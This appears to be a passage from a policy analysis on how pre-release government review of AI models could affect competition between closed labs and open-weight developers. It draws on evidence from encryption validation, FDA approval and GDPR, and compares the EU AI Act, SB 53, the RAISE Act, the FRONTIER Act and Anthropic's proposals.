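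For AI, the result about first entrants favours open developers. Closed labs usually reach a new level of ability first, so they would go through review while officials were still working out how to test such models. An open developer that reached the same level four to seven months later might face a shorter review. But the first open model at that level would raise new questions, such as how much fine-tuning the testers should try, and its developer could wait longest.

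The finding on guidelines is also a reason not to keep the August framework secret. Wheeler made a similar point about encryption software, saying that the CMVP appeared to treat its interpretations of the standard as confidential, which made the time and cost of a validation harder to predict.

Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA loosened its rules for some established types of device but not others. Companies produced more and better new technologies of the affected types. The increase was largest among small firms and those with little experience of regulation. More companies entered these markets, and the prices of medical procedures that used the devices fell. A summary of the research, published under the same title by the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, estimates that extending the change to 2,500 more device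 types could be worth up to $55 billion a year.

That estimate assumes that the other types would respond in the same way. The FDA had chosen devices that it already understood well, so the result applies more to testing familiar products than to testing new and possibly dangerous ones. It would support exempting AI models that are well behind the frontier, but it is weaker evidence for exempting a model with abilities that nobody has assessed.

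### Drugs: large firms may have gained

In *Regulation and Firm Size*, Thomas (1990) asked whether FDA rules affected large and small drug companies differently. Research might have become less productive for reasons unrelated to the FDA, for example because scientists had already found the easier drugs, so Thomas used productivity trends in Britain as a comparison and attributed the remaining difference to US regulation.

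Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest companies also became somewhat less productive, but they apparently gained overall because they faced less competition and sold more. Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this outcome, but the outcome does not show that large companies had asked for the rules. An impartial official could produce the same result by trusting data from a familiar company more than data from a newcomer.

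The comparison between American and British companies is valid only if nothing else affected them differently, which is a strong assumption over several decades. The effect is likely to be much smaller for AI, because a drug company has to run years of clinical trials before it can sell a drug, whereas an AI review takes weeks. The finding that applies best to AI is that large companies gained because their small competitors produced fewer new drugs. A review that closed labs and open developers could all afford would not have this effect.

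### European privacy law: costs without a test

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies collect and use personal data. It shows how compliance costs alone can affect competition, because it doesn't require companies to submit products for testing before launch.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%.

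A large company can gain market share while losing customers if its smaller competitors lose a larger fraction of theirs. Suppose the biggest supplier has 50 of 100 contracts. If it loses 4 and its smaller competitors lose 11, it has 46 of the remaining 85, and its share rises from 50% to 54%.

*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that market concentration rose. Most suppliers lost share, while Google, the largest, gained. Websites with audiences outside the EU also cut back on their use of suppliers, even though the law did not apply to them.

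The overall effect may have been brief. Johnson and colleagues found that supplier use and concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. Early sales figures for AI could be misleading in the same way, because cautious companies that avoided unreviewed models in the first months after the August framework might not still be avoiding them a year later.

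The effects on apps look more serious. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and cut the number of new ones by about half. Using a model of the market, the paper estimated that the law would reduce app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third each in the long run.

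After the EU's data protection law took effect, the number of new apps fell by 47% and the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. The law seems to have kept out good products about as often as bad ones, perhaps because developers can't tell in advance which of their apps will succeed. European apps also became less intrusive, which was the purpose of the law, according to the same article.

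Nearly every app in the store was exposed to the law, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes Google made to the store at the time. Goldberg warns in *Balancing act protecting privacy protecting competition* that some apparent losses from the GDPR may only reflect websites recording fewer of their visitors. This problem matters more for studies of web traffic and sales than for counts of apps or suppliers.

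Privacy rules can also increase demand. *The bright side of the GDPR* (Choe, Matsushima and Shekhar, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that people who worry about privacy may start using a service once they can refuse to share their data, which can benefit both the company and its customers. AI review could similarly help developers if it reassured buyers who would otherwise have avoided AI, but only the developers allowed to take part would benefit directly.

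The GDPR applied to companies of every size and to hobbyists with a single app. A review limited to frontier models would reach far fewer developers, and most of them are rich. The app results are therefore a better guide to what might happen if the government set a low capability threshold or reviewed every fine-tuned version of a model.

### When testing favoured large or proprietary firms

| Rule | Who had to comply | Who did worse |
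|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140 | Suppliers of encryption software to the US government | Open-source projects without a sponsor |
| Medical device approval | Sellers of new high-risk devices | First entrants, and probably small firms |
| Drug approval | All sellers of new drugs | Small drug companies |
| GDPR | Companies handling the personal data of people in the EU | Small web suppliers and new apps |
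| US review of AI models, 2026 | Nobody by law | No measured effect yet |

OpenSSL's certificate mattered because federal agencies could not use the software without it. Such a requirement can also lead foreign companies to submit products for review. Alibaba Cloud and the camera maker Hikvision, both Chinese, had products on NIST's list of those under review in November. A Chinese AI lab currently has little reason to submit a model, because neither the June order nor federal purchasing rules make review a condition of sale for AI. If review became a condition while open models remained ineligible, their developers would be worse off than OpenSSL was in 2006, because OpenSSL could at least apply.

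The fixed cost of testing hurt producers most when they had little money or no way to recover the expense. OpenSSL had both problems and needed a sponsor. The closest match among AI developers is a small team that fine-tunes a public model and gives away the result, and it would probably need a sponsor too.

How long testing took also mattered. NIST's last 30 encryption validations took an average of 348 days, according to a later CyberScoop article. That is much longer than a 30-day AI review and nearly three times the typical four-month lead of closed AI models over open ones.

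The rule for modified versions is the testing condition most likely to affect open and closed AI models differently. Requiring a new test after every change makes sense for encryption software, because the government wants to know that an agency is running exactly the code that passed. AI review is mainly meant to guard against attackers, who won't submit their modified copies, so the same requirement would achieve much less.

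## Which rules would treat open and closed developers evenly?

Identical rules can have unequal effects. The open-source project OpenSSL had to pass the same tests as proprietary encryption software, but it struggled to pay for them, and its users lost the certificate whenever they changed the code. For AI models, "even treatment" could mean the same procedure for open and closed developers, the same cost relative to each developer's size, or the same remaining risk once a model is in use. A rule that meets one of these standards can still fail the others.

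### Why the three standards conflict

Suppose a closed lab and an open developer have equally capable models, and criminals could do $100 million of harm a year with either one without safeguards. The closed lab's safeguards prevent 90% of that harm, while the open model's prevent 20% because many users remove them. Criminals then do $10 million of harm a year with the closed model and $80 million with the open one.

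If the government tests both models for 30 days and lets both launch, the procedure treats them the same, but the open model leaves eight times as much risk. If the government instead caps each model's expected harm at $10 million, only the closed model can launch. To meet the cap, the open developer would need a model that could do only $12.5 million of harm without safeguards, an eighth of the closed model's level.

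| Rule | Same procedure? | Same cost relative to size? | Same residual risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review closed models and exempt open ones | No | No | No |
| Give every model above a capability threshold the same test, at the developer's expense | Yes | No | No |
| Give the same test, but pay for it with a levy on revenue | Yes | Nearly | No |
| Allow release only if expected harm is below a fixed limit | Yes, but open models fail more often | No | Roughly |

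Residual risk also depends on what attackers can already get. If they can download an equally capable model elsewhere, publishing another one might add only $5 million of harm a year instead of $80 million. Counting only this added harm (the marginal risk) would help open developers that match models already available, but not the first one to publish a model at a new level of ability.

### Rules in the EU, California and New York

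The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

The relief ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Above that level, both open and closed developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

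A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. A model that uses 50 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU threshold.

The same procedure doesn't suit both kinds of model equally well, because an open developer cannot watch for misuse on other people's machines. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice accounts for this by encouraging open developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

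California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to the legal text on Counsel Stack. The law makes no exception for open weights. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses similar tests of computing power and revenue. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* notes that both states require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

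These state laws apply the same procedure to all large companies and keep costs lower for small ones. Meta has the same duties whether or not it publishes its weights, while an open-model start-up avoids most of them until it has substantial sales. Before passing SB 53, California's legislature eased the requirements further by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits.

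The rules are less clear for small teams that fine-tune large models. SB 53 counts the computing power for "the original training run" as well as any later fine-tuning, so a start-up that spent a few thousand dollars modifying a very large open model might count as a frontier developer, though not as a large one. The European Commission's clearer guidelines generally make a company responsible for a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original computing power.

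No developer is known to have delayed a model, cancelled it or switched between open and closed release because of the AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Meta withheld some Llama models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, but that dispute was mainly about training on Europeans' personal data.

None of these laws makes a developer wait for a government test, so the lack of evidence is unsurprising. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The laws are therefore weak evidence about what a compulsory review would do.

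### Should computing power, company size or ability decide who is covered?

Computing power is easy to measure before a model is finished, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, pointed out in 2024 that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

A rule based on computing power could favour open developers that follow the closed labs. A developer that distils a closed model, or fine-tunes a public one, may reach the same ability with much less computing power. The rule could then cover the original model but not an equally dangerous copy.

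A single capability threshold would treat open and closed developers evenly by covering models that can do the same harm, however their developers trained or released them. But officials would have to test a model to find out whether the rule applied to it. They could limit the number of tests by testing only models above a low compute threshold, then use the results to choose which ones needed a full review. Fine-tuned models would need a separate check, because they could become dangerous without much additional compute.

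The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested instead that rules apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. This would treat open and closed release evenly, since a company's budget doesn't depend on whether it publishes its weights. A small team would also know in advance that it is exempt. The drawback is that a cheap model can be dangerous too.

### A reason to test closed models first

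In its 2024 report, NTIA found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and act if the marginal risks clearly outweighed the benefits. President Trump rescinded the executive order that called for the report in January 2025, so the recommendation is now mainly of historical interest.

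NTIA's principled case for treating open and closed developers differently is still useful. It recommended encouraging audits of closed models, and requiring them where the law allowed, especially for models more capable than the best open ones. Those models show what open models will soon be able to do, and NTIA called the time before open models catch up a "policymaking runway".

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models match closed models at hacking four to seven months after the closed models are released. A government that tested a closed model one month before its release would therefore have about five to eight months before an open model matched it. Hospitals and banks could use that time to repair their systems, and officials could decide whether the open model needed restrictions.

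This argument supports testing closed models first, but not exempting an open model that has reached the frontier, because no closed model would have provided an early warning. NTIA itself wanted the government to define which open models should undergo testing before their developers published the weights, and to make the results public where possible.

### The main bill in Congress

The leading federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). One sponsor, Scott Franklin, argued in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

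The bill varies duties by the developer's size and contains no exemption for open models. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it by the time of release. "Large" developers must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. "Very large" ones must hire a licensed organisation to assess them at least every six months. No developer has to wait for government approval before a normal release, so the bill would cause less delay than a 30-day review.

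If a developer has already offered a model as a hosted service, it must publish another report when releasing the weights requires a new risk assessment, because the release then counts as a "substantial modification". This seems reasonable, since the risks change when users can remove the safeguards, and a report costs much less than a full review.

The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals possible. An order would normally also cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model.

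An order would do little about copies of an open model that people had already downloaded, because it binds outsiders only if they know about it and act together with the developer. A careful official would therefore have reason to act against a dangerous open model before its weights were public.

The bill could also reduce informal pressure on developers. It would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That might stop the government from using export controls for the same purpose, as it arguably did with Anthropic in June.

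The bill's test for very large developers is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An open developer could count independent research and private use among those benefits. It would have more trouble arguing that its model adds little to what attackers already have, because the bill disregards publicly available information only if it comes from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The developer could not meet that condition by pointing to a Chinese open model that gives the same answers.

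### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) also proposes "holding all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards", whether they are open or closed. It would let a government agency act if an evaluator found that a model, as deployed with its safeguards, still posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

That standard is the same for everyone, but it would favour closed labs when two models have equal abilities. An evaluator would count a closed lab's filters towards safety but would have to discount safeguards that users of an open model could remove. This advantage reflects a real difference in risk, so it is not by itself evidence that Anthropic designed the rule to hurt competitors.

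The thresholds for company size matter more to an open start-up. Reflection, for example, has a computing contract that costs $1.8 billion a year, while its sales are probably still small.

| Rule | Training compute | Money test | Would Reflection meet the money test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 operations | None | Not needed |
| SB 53, large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Probably not yet |
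| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years | On spending by January 2027, but perhaps not on revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, over three years | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion in annual AI research and development | Probably, on spending |

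Because of the word "or", Anthropic's framework would place its full set of duties, including regular outside evaluations and a risk report every six months, on a well-funded developer that had hardly sold anything. The FRONTIER Act would impose its duties only once the developer had some revenue. Anthropic's version does better on residual risk, since a model's danger doesn't depend on its sales, but worse on cost relative to income. It would treat a closed start-up with the same budget the same way.

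In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, described it as a translation of the June framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Published accounts of the draft don't mention any separate treatment of open weights.

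Anthropic's draft bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act in at least two ways. Evaluators could certify themselves instead of needing a licence, according to Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026). Labs could also pay their evaluators, provided the payment does not depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering easy, cheap audits. Such audits would reduce the fixed cost for a small developer, but buyers and officials would learn less from them.

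The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer and its users. This would protect all developers against arbitrary decisions. If the court ruled only after a model was published, the requirement would reduce safety most for open models.

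*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to change the draft. Both the leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act would override some state laws on frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53 and the RAISE Act as examples. A small developer would find one federal rule simpler to follow than several state rules, but if Congress chose a bad rule, the states could do less to correct it.

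### Making openness depend on test results

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a model's test results determine how widely its developer may share it. Most models would remain open to everyone. For a model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download the weights. Others could run experiments on it in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

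The proposal borrows from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access under security rules. It aims for similar residual risk across models and gives developers options between full publication and none. A developer whose model failed the test for open release could still supply it to universities or sell access through a hosted service.

Leaks are the main weakness of sharing weights only with approved users. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and somebody posted them online about a week later. If each of 20 approved users had a 1% chance of leaking a model in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%, and with 200 users it would be 87%. A sandbox reduces this risk, but users lose the control and privacy that come with having their own copy.

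Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. They also warn against a European system that examines closed models rigorously while equally capable open ones get little oversight. Their tiers would instead base differences in treatment on risk, but the commercial burden would still fall mostly on open developers, because closed labs already keep their weights private.

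### Design choices for a fairer review

Review affects competition through delay, fixed costs, endorsement, privileged information and uncertainty. A government could weaken these effects without first deciding which definition of fairness is best. Some ways of doing so would reduce safety or secrecy considerably more than others.

| Design choice | Effects it would weaken | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
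| Published criteria | Uncertainty, privileged information and endorsement | Reveals which abilities worry officials and makes it easier to stay just below the threshold |
| A fixed deadline | Delay and uncertainty | Testers may run out of time |
| Publicly funded testing | Fixed cost | Little direct cost to safety or secrecy, but someone else has to pay |
| Review by model family | Fixed cost and delay | May miss a variant that is much more dangerous |
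| Tests on fine-tuned versions | Endorsement and uncertainty, by making results for open models more informative | Takes longer, and the methods may need to stay secret |
| Staged release of weights | Delay | The hosted model can still be misused during the review |

Publishing the criteria for testing would probably achieve the most for the least effort. The government could explain who may apply, which abilities it tests, how long each stage lasts and how a developer can appeal, while keeping the test questions classified. It could also set a score on a public benchmark at which developers should contact it. For example, a trigger of 50% on ExploitBench would have flagged GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4%, but not GLM-5.2. Some developers might deliberately keep their scores low, so officials would still need to test a sample of models below the trigger.

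Letting any developer apply for testing would matter as much as publishing the threshold. An open developer could then seek a result to show customers, who would be less likely to mistake an ineligible model for one that had failed. The government would need a way to limit applications, or testers could spend their time on weak models whose developers wanted publicity.

A deadline is most valuable to companies with large running costs. Reflection would need a $150 million reserve to cover its main computing contract during a fixed 30-day wait. If the review could last 120 days, a cautious investor would want a $600 million reserve, even if most reviews ended much sooner. A useful deadline would also cover the stage between trusted partners' access and general release, which the June order leaves open-ended.

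The law would have to specify what happens when the testing deadline passes. If the developer may then release the model, it has a reason to cooperate slowly. Starting the testing period only when testers have full access would reduce that incentive. Officials could also request one extension with written reasons, perhaps only for abilities they had never seen before.

Public funding would come closest to charging developers in proportion to their size. Suppose the government reviews six models a year at $2 million each and recovers the $12 million through a levy on revenue. If a lab earning $20 billion and a start-up earning $40 million were the only ones paying, each would pay about 0.06% of its revenue, which is about $24,000 for the start-up. Developers would still have to supply staff to help the testers, so small companies would remain at some disadvantage.

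Anthropic's framework suggests pooling funding for evaluators and assigning the best ones at random, so that labs cannot choose a lenient one. This could make results more reliable and testing cheaper for small developers. Large labs might object to paying for their competitors' tests, and the objection would be fair if those competitors submitted many minor versions for free.

Reviewing models by family would avoid repeating full tests on compressed or slightly modified versions, but deciding when a variant needs its own review is difficult. A compute rule like the Commission's one-third test would probably miss modest fine-tuning that greatly improved a model's hacking ability. Anthropic's framework would use a better trigger, requiring a report when a model is "materially more capable" than the developer's earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. Officials could require new tests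 under the same two conditions.

Rules also need to specify who is responsible for modified versions of a model. A draft statute by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. The original publisher would then not be responsible for thousands of changes it did not make. But a 20-person company could fall under rules written for a frontier lab, unless the rules exempted changes that did not increase dangerous abilities.

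Testing fine-tuned versions would bring the procedure closer to equal residual risk. A simple principle would be to test each model in the most dangerous form that an ordinary customer or moderately skilled attacker could produce. For an open model, testers would remove the safeguards and try some fine-tuning. For a closed model, they would try to get past the filters and would also use any fine-tuning service the lab sells.

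The government could limit the expense by giving every attempt the same budget, say $100,000 of computing. An attacker with more money might do better, so passing would not prove that a model was permanently safe. But a known budget would stop officials from testing an open model indefinitely and let buyers compare its result with those of other models. The government could publish the score and keep the training recipe secret.

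Under staged release, an open developer could sell a hosted service while testers finished examining the weights. Officials could treat every model as closed until its weights are public, so that labs could not gain an advantage by promising to publish later. The hosted launch would then face the same review as any closed model, and publishing the weights later would require only a further check on what changes when users have them.

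A developer without its own service could license a cloud company to host the model during the check. This would help less if its customers wanted private copies, as Reflection's scientific users do. Those customers could try the hosted version, but they couldn't customise the model or use it with confidential data until the weights were released.
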